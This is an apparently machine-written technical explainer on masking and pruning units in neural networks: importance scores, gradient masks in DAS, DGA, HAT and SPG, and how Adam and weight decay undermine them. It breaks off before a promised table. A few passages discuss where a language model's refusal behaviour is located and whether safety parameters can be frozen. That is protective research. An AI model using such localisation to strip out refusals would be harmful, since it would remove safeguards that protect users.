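# Soft masks and hard pruning: suppressing important parts of a neural network during training without removing them

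## What does it mean to mask a unit, and how is a unit judged important?

A neural network computes its answers using adjustable numbers called weights, and training changes those weights to improve the answers. Masking limits how much a chosen part of the network changes during training, or reduces that part's output, without removing it. The parts of interest here are those that matter most for some ability. For example, someone teaching a language model medical vocabulary may want to protect the parts that carry its general grammar. Someone who fears that a chatbot's refusal of dangerous requests depends on a few neurons may want to silence those neurons temporarily, so that training builds the refusal elsewhere too. Structured pruning starts from similar measurements of importance but permanently deletes whole parts, usually the least important ones, to make a network smaller or faster.

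### Units, gradients and gates

A unit is any part of a network that one can mask as a whole. The simplest is the neuron, which multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and outputs a single number. In image networks, a unit can be a channel, which is the output of one filter applied across the whole image. In transformers, the design behind today's language models, a unit can also be an attention head. For each word in a text, a head computes how relevant the other words are and outputs a weighted average of information from them. A layer runs several heads in parallel and adds up their outputs.

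Each training step begins with a forward pass, in which data run through the network from input to output. A formula called the loss then turns the output into one number for how wrong it was. For a language model this is usually minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next word. A backward pass follows, and it yields the gradient: for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. Each weight then takes a small step in the opposite direction. Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, use the rule in its plainest form:

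new weight = old weight − γ × gradient

The learning rate γ sets the size of the step. A weight of 0.50 with a gradient of 2 and a learning rate of 0.01 becomes 0.48. A gradient mask multiplies the gradient in this formula by some factor. With a factor of 0.1, the weight becomes 0.498 instead.

To act on a unit's output one needs a gate, a number g that multiplies the output o before the rest of the network receives it:

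gated output = g × o

The unit's output is unchanged at g = 1, zero at g = 0, and halved at g = 0.5. A head outputs a list of numbers, and the same g multiplies all of them.

In *Skeletonization*, a paper from the late 1980s on trimming networks, Mozer and Smolensky attached a gating coefficient, g, to every unit to find out which units a network could do without. Removing each unit in turn and measuring how much the error rises over the whole training set would take on the order of n × p runs for n units and p training examples. Mozer and Smolensky instead used the rate at which the error changes as g moves away from 1. Backpropagation computes this derivative for all units together, so the gates never have to leave 1 and serve only as a notational convenience.

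### The importance score

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, applied the idea to attention heads, in a form that later work on masking took over. Their importance score for a unit is

I = average over the data of | ∂L/∂g |, taken at g = 1

where L is the loss on one example and the bars mean that only the size of the derivative counts.

Raising g from 1 to 1 + ε changes the unit's output from o to o + εo. By the chain rule, the loss then changes by εo times its gradient with respect to that output, so ∂L/∂g = o · ∂L/∂o. For a head, o and ∂L/∂o are lists, which are multiplied entry by entry and summed. A unit scores high when its output is large and the loss is sensitive to that output. A unit with a large output scores near zero if nothing downstream depends on that output.

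A negative derivative means that the head helps on that example, since turning it up would lower the loss, while a positive derivative marks a potentially harmful head (*Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination*, 2025). Michel and colleagues found it crucial to take the absolute value before averaging, because otherwise strongly positive and strongly negative values from different examples cancel.

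Suppose a network has two units, A and B. Its prediction is the sum of their gated outputs, with both gates set to 1, and its loss is the squared difference between prediction and target. On the first example, A outputs 3 and B outputs 1, so the prediction is 4, and the target is 3. On the second, A outputs 2 and B outputs 1, so the prediction is 3, and the target is 4. The loss is 1 both times. The derivative of the loss with respect to a gate is 2 × (prediction − target) × the unit's output. For A's gate, this is 2 × 1 × 3 = 6 on the first example and 2 × (−1) × 2 = −4 on the second.

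| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative, first example | 6 | 2 |
| Derivative, second example | −4 | −2 |
| Importance score (signs dropped) | 5 | 2 |
| Average with signs kept | 1 | 0 |
| Actual change in average loss on removal | +5.5 | +1 |

The score puts A well ahead of B, and actual removal agrees. With the signs kept, B would look irrelevant.

Computing the score takes one forward and one backward pass over the data, about as much computation as ordinary training. Michel and colleagues removed heads in order of increasing score and could remove about 20% of them in a translation model, and 40% in the language model BERT, before performance noticeably suffered. Ranking the heads by the measured effect of removing each one alone was slower and gave worse results. Ke, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Pre-training of Language Models*, extended the score to neurons as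 well as heads and found a substitute for cases where the original training data are unavailable. *Importance Scoring of Transformer Attention Heads in Learning Tabular Data* (2026) recomputes a version of the score at every pass through the training set.

### Where the score misleads

The derivative is the slope of the loss at g = 1, but silencing a unit takes g all the way to 0, so the derivative can mispredict the effect. For unit A on the first example above, the slope of 6 implies that removing the unit should cut the loss by 6, but the loss starts at 1 and cannot fall below zero. Removing the unit actually raises the loss by 3. The same gap appears in Mozer and Smolensky's results. In a toy task with one decisive input, removing that input raised the error by 5.36, while the derivative had suggested 0.46. The derivative still ranked that input far above the other three, which hardly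 mattered, and for many purposes that ranking is enough.

In larger networks, gradient estimates can rank an important unit too low. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared these estimates with real interventions in language models of 124 million to 9 billion parameters. Each intervention replaced a component's output with its output on a different input. If the replacement were zero, the gradient estimate would equal the gate derivative, up to its sign. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ran from 7% to 69% of the range of true effects, depending on the model and task. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by gradient estimate. Most of the error came from curvature in the network downstream of the component, which a gradient does not capture. *AtP* (Kramár et al., 2024) had already described two ways such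 estimates can miss an important component. A head's attention can be saturated, with weights so lopsided that small changes barely move them, or positive and negative effects can cancel.

The choice of loss can also hide a unit's importance. The gradient of a squared error shrinks to zero as the output nears the target, so examples the network has already learned contribute little. Mozer and Smolensky built a task in which one unit handled fifteen cases and another handled a single exception. With an absolute error, the derivatives for these units were 1.49 and 0.17. With the squared error they were 0.029 and 0.033, which ranked the units in the wrong order, because the network learned the exception last and its remaining error there was larger. The logarithmic loss of language models has the same problem, since its gradient also approaches zero as the probability of the correct word approaches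 1.

Redundant units are harder to score. Suppose two units each feed a 1 into a neuron whose output cannot exceed 1. Their sum is 2, so a small change to either gate doesn't affect the output, and both units score zero. Removing either one is harmless, but removing both reduces the output to zero.

Real networks contain arrangements of this kind. GPT-2 small relies heavily on three heads to complete a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) silenced all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the model's margin in favour of "Mary" fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads roughly tripled their direct contribution. They also proved that information about single units, gathered in the intact model, can be identical for a dormant backup and a unit that does nothing. The best score they tried based on such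 information identified the eight backups with an accuracy of 0.665, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Comparing each head's effect before and after removing the main three raised the accuracy to 0.941.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backup components lie dormant until others are silenced, and treat silencing as one point on a graded scale. In four language models, they gradually weakened the signal of one or two key neurons and measured how much later components contributed to a true-or-false verdict. For 68 of 81 components, the contribution changed reliably and almost linearly with the amount of weakening. Most of the 68 were already coupled to the key neurons in the intact model in a way that opposed them, and this opposition eased as the signal weakened. This is consistent with the proof by Gong and colleagues, because the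 proof concerns information about individual units, while the coupling is a relation between two units. Neither experiment changed any weights, so the compensation was already present and not learned in response to the silencing.

Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, found the mismatch running in the other direction. In small transformers that sort numbers, some components had large gradients although removing one of them cost only 3.1 points of accuracy on average. Ye concludes that gradients overrate them. Yet removing them together cost 43.8 points, so for anyone who masks units in groups the high rating was closer to the truth than the one-at-a-time test. (Ye measured the gradient on the weights, which is a cruder quantity than the gate derivative.)

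A unit's importance score also depends on the data used to compute it. Michel and colleagues compared the effect of removing each head on two test sets from different domains. The effects had a correlation above 0.5, and the most influential heads tended to be the same. Liu, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *GPrune-LLM*, ranked neurons by their activations. The ranking barely changed on a new sample of the same text (a correlation of 0.98), but the correlation fell to 0.62 on a different collection of text.

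The evidence is mixed on whether a fixed set of parameters is responsible for refusing harmful requests. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) used ten datasets separately to locate these parameters. The number of components found with all ten, divided by the number found with at least one, was between 0.28 and 0.72 in most settings, and between 0.28 and 0.46 for a gradient-based score on single weights. This measure is strict, since a component missed with only one dataset counts as a miss, but the results are still hard to reconcile with a single set of safety parameters that any reasonable dataset would reveal. *NeST* (2026), which uses a classifier trained on activations instead of gradients, reports a stable choice of safety neurons, but across only two collections of harmful prompts, a much easier test than ten.

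Importance scores also go out of date. *Greedy-Gnorm* (2026) warns that removing an attention head shifts the gradients, so earlier scores become a poor guide to which head to remove next. Scores also change during training. In a small translation model, Michel and colleagues found that most heads mattered about equally in the first two passes through the data, but a clear group of dispensable heads had formed by the tenth.

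### What a mask changes, and what it is for

Two questions separate the interventions that go by similar names: whether the unit's output changes, and whether the updates to its weights change.

| | Is the unit's output changed? | Are its updates changed? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient mask | No | Yes, scaled down by a factor |
| Freezing | No | Yes, stopped altogether |
| Forward mask | Yes, multiplied by g | Yes, as a side effect |
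| Structured pruning | Yes, gone for good | No weights remain to update |

A forward mask also scales the gradient of the unit's weights by g, by the chain rule, because the loss depends on those weights only through g × o. Silencing a unit completely (g = 0) therefore freezes its weights under the plain update rule, while all the other units keep learning in a network that now computes something different.

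The word "soft" can describe masks throughout this table, and people use it for three separate properties. It can mean that the mask takes graded values between 0 and 1, where a hard mask is exactly 0 or 1. It can also mean that the mask acts only in the backward pass and leaves the output unchanged. Ke and colleagues' "soft-masking" has both of these properties. Finally, it can mean that the mask is temporary, unlike pruning. A mask can easily have one of these properties without the others. For example, a gate held at exactly 0 for a thousand steps and then returned to 1 is temporary but has hard values. It is clearest to use "soft" only for graded values, "gradient mask" for a mask that acts only in the backward pass, and "lifting" for the end of a temporary mask.

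Masks on important units serve two opposite purposes. One is to preserve what the units have learned. Ke and colleagues train a model on one subject after another and limit the updates to units that matter for earlier subjects, so that new material does not overwrite them. Li and colleagues envision freezing safety-related parameters before further training, which has the same aim. The other purpose is to make the rest of the network learn to do what the important units do. Setting their gates near 0 worsens the output and raises the loss, so gradient updates change weights elsewhere to compensate.

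The effect of an error in the importance score depends on whether the mask is meant to protect important units or silence them. New training can overwrite a unit that should have been protected. If a unit that should have been silenced is missed, it keeps doing the job, so the loss barely rises and training puts little pressure on other units to learn. Backup heads like those in GPT-2 small are obvious candidates for this second error, since silencing the three main heads there reduced the model's margin by only about a tenth.

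## How does a gradient mask slow learning in important units?

A gradient mask protects important units by using each unit's importance score to slow changes to that unit's weights. Ke and colleagues developed one such method, DAS, for a language model that trains on one subject after another without access to the text of earlier subjects. They used RoBERTa, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In their main experiment, they trained it on restaurant reviews, computational linguistics papers, AI papers, phone reviews, biomedical papers and camera reviews, in that order.

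### DAS step by step

1. Before any new training, score every attention head and neuron for its importance to the general knowledge already in the model.
2. Train on the next subject. At every step, multiply the gradient of each unit's weights by one minus the unit's importance.
3. When training on that subject ends, score every unit again on a sample of the subject's text.
4. For each unit, keep the larger of the old and the new score, and return to step 2.

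With I for the importance kept so far, a number between 0 and 1, the mask is

masked gradient = (1 − I) × gradient

All the weights in a unit share the same importance value, I. The mask does not change the forward pass, so training on a new subject can use everything the network already computes.

Suppose three units have the scores below after the first subject. During the second subject, a weight in each unit receives a gradient of 2. The example uses the plain update rule with a learning rate of 0.01.

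| | Unit X | Unit Y | Unit Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance for general knowledge | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Importance for the first subject | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Larger of the two | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Factor on the gradient | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Step in the second subject | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.012 |

Averaging the scores would have given unit X an importance of 0.55 and more than quadrupled its step. Taking the maximum avoids this, but protection can then only grow. By the sixth subject, each unit has six scores, one for general knowledge and five for earlier subjects. If each scoring heavily protected a fifth of the units, 74% of the units would be heavily protected if the six selections were unrelated, and 20% if they were identical. The room left for new learning therefore depends on how much the selections overlap.

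DAS also adds a second term to the loss, which, unlike the mask, uses the importance scores in a forward pass. The model processes each text once normally and once with every unit's output multiplied by its importance score, which leaves mainly the protected units active. The added term lowers the loss when the two resulting representations differ more. Ke and colleagues intend this to encourage the model to learn things the protected units do not already represent. Any benefit of DAS may therefore come partly from this term rather than the mask.

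### Scoring general knowledge without the original data

Step 3 is straightforward because the subject's text is available. RoBERTa learns by predicting words hidden in a sentence, and the gate derivatives are computed from the loss on those predictions. A sample of 1.64 million tokens (words or pieces of words) was enough.

Step 1 is harder because its natural loss would be the prediction loss on RoBERTa's original training text, which people who download a model rarely have. Computing that loss on restaurant reviews instead would find the units that matter for those reviews.

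The way around this uses dropout, a common training technique that sets a random selection of a network's internal values to zero on each pass. Ke and colleagues feed the same text through the model twice. Dropout removes different values each time, so the two representations of the text differ a little. They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions P and Q over the same options:

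KL(P, Q) = sum over the options of P × log(P / Q)

If one pass gives two options probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the other gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.4), or about 0.09 with natural logarithms. Identical distributions give 0. The divergence replaces the loss in the importance score, so a unit scores high if a small change to its gate would strongly change the divergence. The procedure needs no labels and no original data. In their slides on the method, Ke and colleagues specify that it uses text from only the first new subject, since later training would already have changed the model.

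The reasoning is that a unit with a strong influence on the model's robustness to noise probably matters to what the model knows. This link is indirect, so a unit that carries knowledge could still score low if dropout barely disturbs that knowledge.

Ke and colleagues checked the proxy in two ways. In one, they computed the attention heads' scores separately for each of the six subjects and compared the resulting lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists are proportional. Each subject's average similarity to the others was between 0.89 and 0.92. Some of this similarity is expected even without agreement, because importance scores are never negative, and two unrelated lists of numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a similarity of about 0.75. The agreement also shows only that the proxy is stable, and a stable proxy could still measure something other than general knowledge.

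In the other, more informative check, Ke and colleagues computed the general scores on Wikipedia, a reasonable stand-in for general text, once with the ordinary word-prediction loss and once with the dropout proxy. They then ran the whole method and measured the average F1 score (classification quality from 0 to 100) on six tasks. The average was 76.39 with the ordinary loss and 77.75 with the proxy, compared with 77.93 when the proxy used the first subject's text. They suggest that the ordinary loss finds units suited to Wikipedia in particular. The gap between the two losses is around 1.4 points over five runs, and the results of unprotected training had a standard deviation of about 1.2 between runs, so this is moderate evidence for the proxy.

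### From raw scores to a factor

Raw importance scores have no upper limit, so 1 − I would make no sense without rescaling. DAS subtracts the mean of each layer's scores from each score and divides the result by their standard deviation. The resulting value, z, is the number of standard deviations a unit's score lies above or below its layer's average. The tanh function then maps z to a value between −1 and 1.

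Ke and colleagues say the final scores range from 0 to 1, but tanh is negative for every unit below the average, and the formula in their slides has no step after tanh. Taken literally, the formula would multiply the gradient of a unit with a score of −0.5 by 1.5, speeding up its learning.

The predecessor of DAS has the missing step. Ke, Shao and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting a Language Model While Preserving its General Knowledge*, introduced a method called DGA, which adapts a model to a single subject and masks only its attention heads. It scores the heads with the same dropout proxy and takes the absolute value of the tanh:

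factor = 1 − |tanh(z)|

| Head's score relative to the average (z) | Factor in DGA | Factor without the absolute value |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| +1 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 0.24 | 1.76 |
| −2 | 0.04 | 1.96 |

The absolute value keeps the factor between 0 and 1, but it oddly gives a head far below average importance the same protection as one far above it, while a head of average importance learns freely. Since raw scores cannot be negative, z cannot go below minus the mean divided by the standard deviation. When a few heads dominate, this limits the unwanted slowing of unimportant heads but does not eliminate it. For example, if the mean and standard deviation are equal, a head with no importance has z = −1 and learns at a quarter of full speed.

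In each of the six subjects, DGA gave around 20% of the heads an importance of at least 0.8, and another 20% an importance between 0.6 and 0.8. Ke and colleagues take these heads to hold general knowledge, but the rescaling largely determines how many heads fall in each band. If the raw scores followed a bell curve, 27% of the heads would fall in the top band and 22% in the next, whatever the scores measured. Rescaling within each layer, as DAS does, also protects some units in every layer, including layers that contribute little to the model.

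The scheme never completely freezes any unit. In a layer of 12 heads, no head can have an importance score much more than three standard deviations above the mean, so the factor that multiplies its gradient cannot fall below about 0.003.

### Masking single weights

DAS and DGA give every weight in a unit the same protection, although the unit's function may depend on only a few of them. In 2023, Konishi and colleagues introduced SPG, which applies the gradient mask to individual weights in classifiers that learn a series of tasks. SPG scores each weight by the size of the loss gradient on that weight. Much as in DAS, it then squashes the scores with tanh, keeps each weight's largest score from any task so far, and multiplies later gradients by one minus that score. The forward pass is unchanged, so no part of the network is reserved for a single task.

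The gradient on a weight is more useful for deciding what to protect than what to prune, because it measures how much harm a small change to the weight could do. It is a poor guide to pruning because a weight of zero can have a large gradient even though it contributes nothing to the output.

Ke and colleagues argue against protecting weights one by one, because small changes to each of a neuron's weights can add up to a large change in its output. If a neuron has 1,000 inputs of size 1 and every weight rises by 0.001, its weighted sum rises by 1. A mask on the whole neuron slows changes to all of these weights, while a mask on single weights slows changes only to those that score high individually.

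In SPG, each task has its own classification head, a final layer that turns the shared network's output into an answer for that task. SPG slows learning in a new task's head too, even though that head holds nothing worth protecting.

A network with two weights shows why SPG also slows the head. Let w be the shared weight and h the head's weight, and let the prediction be w × h. Both weights start at 1, and the target is 4. Plain gradient descent with small steps takes both to 2. If a mask multiplies w's gradient by 0.1 and h is left unmasked, training ends at w = 1.34 and h = 2.99. The head adjusts while w has hardly moved, and once the error is gone, no gradient is left to improve w. Slowing h by the same factor brings both weights back to 2 but takes ten times as many steps. SPG slows the head according to the average importance in the shared layers, so the head is slowed roughly as much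 as a typical shared weight.

The same example shows a limit of all gradient masks. When every weight has the same factor, the mask is only a lower learning rate, and with enough steps w ends up exactly where it would have gone anyway. A mask limits how fast a weight moves, but not how far, and it keeps no record of where the weight started. If the gradient keeps pointing the same way through the 2,500 steps that DAS trains on each subject, a weight with a factor of 0.1 moves as far as an unmasked weight would in 250 steps. Elastic weight consolidation, an older method, limits distance by adding a penalty to the loss that grows as important weights move away from their old values, which pulls them back. Ke and colleagues consider direct control of each unit's gradient finer and more effective than such a penalty.

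### What the optimiser does to the mask

All the step sizes so far assume the plain rule, under which a factor of 0.1 makes every step a tenth as long. Ke and colleagues trained with Adam, a popular optimiser (the procedure that turns gradients into steps), and they used it for DGA too. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient (m) and one of its square (v). With the usual settings,

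m becomes 0.9 × m + 0.1 × gradient

v becomes 0.999 × v + 0.001 × gradient²

step = γ × m / (√v + ε)

γ is again the learning rate, and ε is a tiny number, usually 0.00000001, that prevents division by zero. Both averages start at zero, and Adam corrects for that in the early steps.

Adam divides m by √v, so its step depends on how consistent the gradients are and hardly at all on how large they are. This is a problem for a gradient mask because multiplying every gradient by a constant c before Adam receives it scales m by c and v by c². This means √v also scales by c, and the two factors cancel.

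Suppose a weight's first two gradients are 4 and 2. At the second step, after Adam's bias correction, m is 2.95 and √v is 3.16, so the weight moves by 0.93 times the learning rate. If a mask multiplies both gradients by 0.1, they become 0.4 and 0.2, m becomes 0.295 and √v becomes 0.316. The weight still moves by 0.93 times the learning rate, so the mask has no effect.

Only ε keeps the cancellation from being exact. For a steady gradient of 0.002, the masked steps compare with the unmasked step as follows.

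| Factor | Plain gradient descent | Adam, mask before the averages | Adam, mask on the finished step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 10% | over 99.9% | 10% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 99.5% | 0.1% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the third column, learning goes from almost full speed at 0.001 to a complete stop at 0. Under Adam, a soft mask has almost no effect, however strong it is, while a hard mask that blocks the gradient completely still works. An experiment that compares soft with hard masks under Adam could therefore be comparing almost no protection with complete protection. Applying the mask to the step after Adam has computed it fixes this, and amounts to giving each weight its own learning rate.

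The cancellation is incomplete when gradients are so small that ε matters. For a steady gradient of 0.0000001, a mask factor of 0.1 cuts the step by 45%.

A mask turned on partway through training also works for a while, because v still reflects the larger, unmasked gradients. Suppose the gradient is steady and the factor drops from 1 to 0.1. After 50 steps the weight moves at 11% of its earlier speed, close to the intended 10%. With the mask unchanged, the speed then rises to 16% after 1,000 steps, 33% after 2,500 and 78% after 5,000.

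The mask's effect also depends on which gradient it scales. In DAS, the factor multiplies the gradients of the unit's own weights. The formula for DGA applies it to the gradient at the attention head's output, and the reduced gradient then flows into earlier layers, where it mixes with gradients from other routes. For example, if a weight in an earlier layer receives a gradient of 3 through a protected head and −1 through a free one, the unmasked total is 2. With a factor of 0.1 on the protected route, the total is −0.7, and the weight moves in the opposite direction. Adam cannot cancel this change, because no positive constant factor turns 2 into −0.7. Adam still cancels the factor for the head's own weights, which receive gradients only through the head's output.

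Whether DAS and DGA had this problem depends on whether the mask was applied before or after Adam computed its step. Ke and colleagues write the mask as an operation on the gradient, which suggests that it came before Adam's averages, but their description does not settle the order. If it did come before, the problem would be worse because the mask factors stay fixed throughout each subject and the instructions for *ContinualLM*, the code library that contains both methods, launch the training script afresh for each one. Unless the script restores Adam's averages from the previous run, v would include no unmasked gradients. The soft masks would then have slowed the protected weights very little, and any benefit would need another explanation, such as the extra term in the loss. If the mask was instead applied to the finished step, the formula gives the true amount of protection.

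### Why a fully masked weight can still move

Freezing is the limiting case of a gradient mask, with a factor of 0. But a weight can still change when its gradient is zero, because an optimiser's updates don't always depend only on the current gradient.

Momentum is one reason a weight can keep moving after its mask factor drops to 0. Adam's m is a running average of recent gradients, so if the weight has been moving steadily, the next step is still 90% as long as the last one, the step after that 81%, and so on. In total, the weight drifts about as far as it would in nine ordinary steps. At the learning rate of 0.0001 that Ke and colleagues used, that is at most about 0.0009, which is harmless for most weights. The drift matters more for someone who switches masks on and off often, since each switch adds a little.

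The other is weight decay, a common training technique that keeps weights small by pulling them towards zero. In AdamW, a widely used variant of Adam, each step shrinks a weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay setting, regardless of the gradient. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay setting of 0.01, a frozen weight loses 0.25% of its value over 2,500 steps. At the same learning rate but with a decay setting of 0.1, it loses 63% over 100,000 steps.

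An older form of weight decay does more damage. It adds a small multiple of the weight to the gradient before Adam processes it. Libraries such as PyTorch do this inside the optimiser, after any mask has been applied to the gradient. For a weight with a factor of 0, the decay term is then the only gradient left, and Adam enlarges it to almost a full step because it divides by the gradient's own scale. A frozen weight of 0.5 would fall to about 0.28 in 2,500 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001, because the mask has removed any loss gradient that might have opposed the decay. Partial masks also strengthen the effect of decay. With a factor of 0.1, the decay term is ten times as large relative to the loss gradient as it would be without the mask.

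To freeze a weight reliably, one leaves it out of the optimiser altogether or resets it to its stored value after each step.

### Why a protected unit can change its function

A unit whose weights are frozen can still change its behavior, because its output depends on its inputs. Suppose a frozen neuron takes input from two earlier neurons with weights of 2 and −1, and outputs the weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. On a certain sentence, the earlier neurons both output 1, so the frozen neuron outputs 2 − 1 = 1. Training on a new subject then changes the earlier outputs for that sentence to 0.6 and 1.3. The weighted sum becomes 1.2 − 1.3 = −0.1, so the frozen neuron now outputs 0 for the same sentence.

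The importance score offers some protection because, by the chain rule, an earlier unit's score includes its effect through every later unit that uses its output. Units that feed an important neuron therefore tend to score higher themselves. But an important neuron in a transformer can have hundreds of inputs, and many small shifts from low-scoring, lightly protected units can add up. Later layers can also change a unit's role. For example, a protected head may keep producing the same output while the weights that receive it change so that it has little effect.

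DGA leaves the most room for this kind of drift because it masks only the attention heads and lets everything between them train freely. DAS also masks the neurons in the other two parts of each layer, which slows the drift without stopping it. Ke and colleagues tried extending DGA's mask to those neurons, and then to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word at the input. The average F1 score was 78.74 with only the heads masked and between 77.71 and 78.42 with the wider masks, so they concluded that masking the heads is enough. However, these scores came from tasks on the subject the model had just trained on, so they measure how well it adapted to new material. A model could score well on these tasks even if its protected heads no longer functioned as they had before.

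## Do soft gradient masks preserve earlier abilities better than hard ones?

In the comparisons so far, networks with hard masks usually forget less, while those with soft masks remain more able to learn. Either kind of mask can give better average performance across all tasks, depending on the number of tasks and the network's capacity.

### How HAT prevents forgetting

A unit's output can change even when its weights are frozen, because its inputs can still change. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Hard Attention to the Task* (Serrà, Surís and colleagues, 2018) solved this problem by combining a hard gradient mask with a forward mask. Its method, HAT, is for image classifiers that learn one task after another and are told which task each image belongs to.

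HAT learns a separate gate for every unit in every task:

gate = sigmoid(s × e)

Here e is a trainable number, and the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. During each pass through the data, s rises from almost 0 to a large value such as 400, so the gates start near 0.5 and end very close to 0 or 1. Training thus selects a sub-network for the task while it learns the weights. Whenever the network runs on that task again, the gates switch off everything outside the sub-network.

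On later tasks, HAT blocks the gradient of any weight that connects two units used by earlier tasks, but a weight from an unused unit into a used one can still change. Suppose an earlier task uses unit R but not unit Q, and a later task raises the Q-to-R weight from 0 to 5. When the earlier task runs, Q's gate is 0, so R still receives 5 × 0 = 0 from Q. Without the forward gates, the new weight would change R's output on the earlier task.

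Serrà and colleagues trained networks on eight image datasets in random order. They scored forgetting on a scale where 0 means performing as well as a network trained on all the datasets together and −1 means performing no better than guessing. After the eighth dataset, HAT scored −0.06, compared with −0.25 for elastic weight consolidation and −0.66 for ordinary training.

Gates that are only almost 0 or 1 can leak. Ke, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Training of Language Models for Few-Shot Learning*, put HAT-style task masks into small trainable modules inside RoBERTa, whose own weights they froze while the modules learned four subjects in turn. They measured the damage with the forgetting rate:

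forgetting rate = average over earlier tasks of (score right after learning the task − score at the end)

A task whose score falls from 80 to 77 contributes 3. A negative rate means that later training improved performance on the earlier tasks. The rate does not measure how well the model learned, so a model that never learns anything has a rate of 0, the same as one that forgets nothing.

With almost-binary gates, the F1 score on a restaurant task fell from 0.64 to 0.44 after the model trained on three more subjects. A gate of 0.999 multiplies the gradient by 0.001, and Ke and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on a few dozen labelled examples magnified the tiny changes that got through. A simpler explanation is that the changes may not have been tiny, because they trained with Adam, which nearly cancels a constant factor of 0.001. Rounding every gate to exactly 0 or 1 lowered the forgetting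 rate from 2.43 to 0.00.

### What hard masks cost

Each new task can permanently freeze more of the network's weights. If every task used a random 30% of the units in each layer, 9% of the weights would be frozen after one task, 69% after five and 94% after ten. HAT slows this down by adding a penalty to the loss for using units that no earlier task uses, while reusing units adds no penalty. But with enough tasks, the network still runs out of trainable weights. In *Parameter-Level Soft-Masking for Continual Learning*, Konishi, Kurokawa and colleagues (2023) trained HAT on 100 tasks of ten ImageNet classes each, and 99.8% of the weights were frozen by the halfway point.

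Hard masks also limit what tasks can gain from each other. A new task can use the output of frozen units but cannot adapt them. An earlier task cannot benefit from later training, because nothing in its sub-network changes. This matters most when the tasks are alike. Konishi and colleagues tested sequences in which each task was to recognise smiles in photographs of a different celebrity, or to read a different person's handwriting. Training without any protection averaged 85.3% accuracy on these sequences, compared with 82.3% for HAT.

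Ke and colleagues also argue for soft masks in their work on DGA, because some attention heads that matter for general knowledge may conflict with the new subject, and a soft mask still lets those heads adjust.

### DAS and HAT in a language model

In the main DAS experiment, Ke and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six subjects in sequence. They then fine-tuned the final model separately on one labelled task per subject and averaged the results over five random seeds. The last column below is calculated by adding five sixths of the forgetting rate to the final score, because the rate covers five of the six tasks.

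| Method | Average F1 at the end | Forgetting rate | Average F1 right after learning each subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sequential training | 76.36 | 1.14 | 77.3 |
| HAT | 66.80 | −0.13 | 66.7 |
| DAS | 77.93 | −1.09 | 77.0 |
| DAS without the soft mask | 77.19 | −0.24 | 77.0 |
| DAS without scores for general knowledge | 76.95 | 0.70 | 77.5 |
| DAS with random importance scores | 76.72 | 0.45 | 77.1 |
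| DAS without the extra loss term | 76.51 | −0.54 | 76.1 |

DAS learned each subject about as well as ordinary training did. It finished ahead because its performance on earlier subjects later improved, while performance under ordinary training got worse.

HAT hardly forgot anything, but it scored almost 7 points below the original RoBERTa, which reached 73.64 without training on any of the subjects. Ke and colleagues attribute the low score to the forward mask. HAT fine-tunes each task on its subject's sub-network alone, so the task can't use much of RoBERTa's general knowledge. Using the whole network for fine-tuning lowered the score further, to 59.93, because the sub-networks had been trained to work separately. The 11-point gap between DAS and HAT is therefore weak evidence about whether soft gradient masks work better than hard ones.

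A fairer test applies the hard mask only to small added modules and keeps RoBERTa's own weights fixed while the model learns the subjects. HAT then scored 74.63 with a forgetting rate of −0.23, against 74.05 and 0.15 for the same modules without protection. The difference favours HAT but is well within the variation between seeds.

Ke and colleagues tested versions of DAS with parts removed. With the soft mask but no extra loss term, the final score was only 0.15 points above ordinary training. The forgetting rate was 1.68 points lower, but the model had also learned each subject less well to begin with, which nearly cancelled the benefit. When the mask was used together with the loss term, it added 0.74 points, though this figure is less certain because the version without the mask also lacked the part of the loss term that depends on importance scores. By either comparison, the mask accounts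 for less than half of DAS's lead of 1.57 points.

Even these contributions are hard to distinguish from chance. The scores had a standard deviation of about 1 point between seeds, so the difference between two five-seed averages has a standard error of around 0.7 points. The full lead of DAS is a little over twice that standard error, and the mask's share of the lead is about one standard error at most. However, DAS beat ordinary training in all five subject orders that Ke and colleagues tried, by between 0.37 and 2.01 points.

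Random importance scores did worse than no mask. The scores affected both the mask and the extra loss term, so either the mistargeted mask or the loss term could be responsible.

The version without the extra loss term also gives weak evidence that Adam did not cancel the mask. It differed from ordinary training only in the mask, and its forgetting rate was −0.54 rather than 1.14. If that difference is real, the mask slowed changes to the protected weights, but Ke and colleagues do not report how much the forgetting rates varied between seeds.

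### SPG and hard masks in image classifiers

Konishi and colleagues compared SPG, the soft mask on individual weights, with a wider range of hard masks. They trained nearly all the networks with stochastic gradient descent, which, unlike Adam, does not cancel a mask factor. The table gives the percent accuracy of SPG, HAT and WSN on tasks with different classes. WSN is a 2022 method that selects and freezes individual weights.

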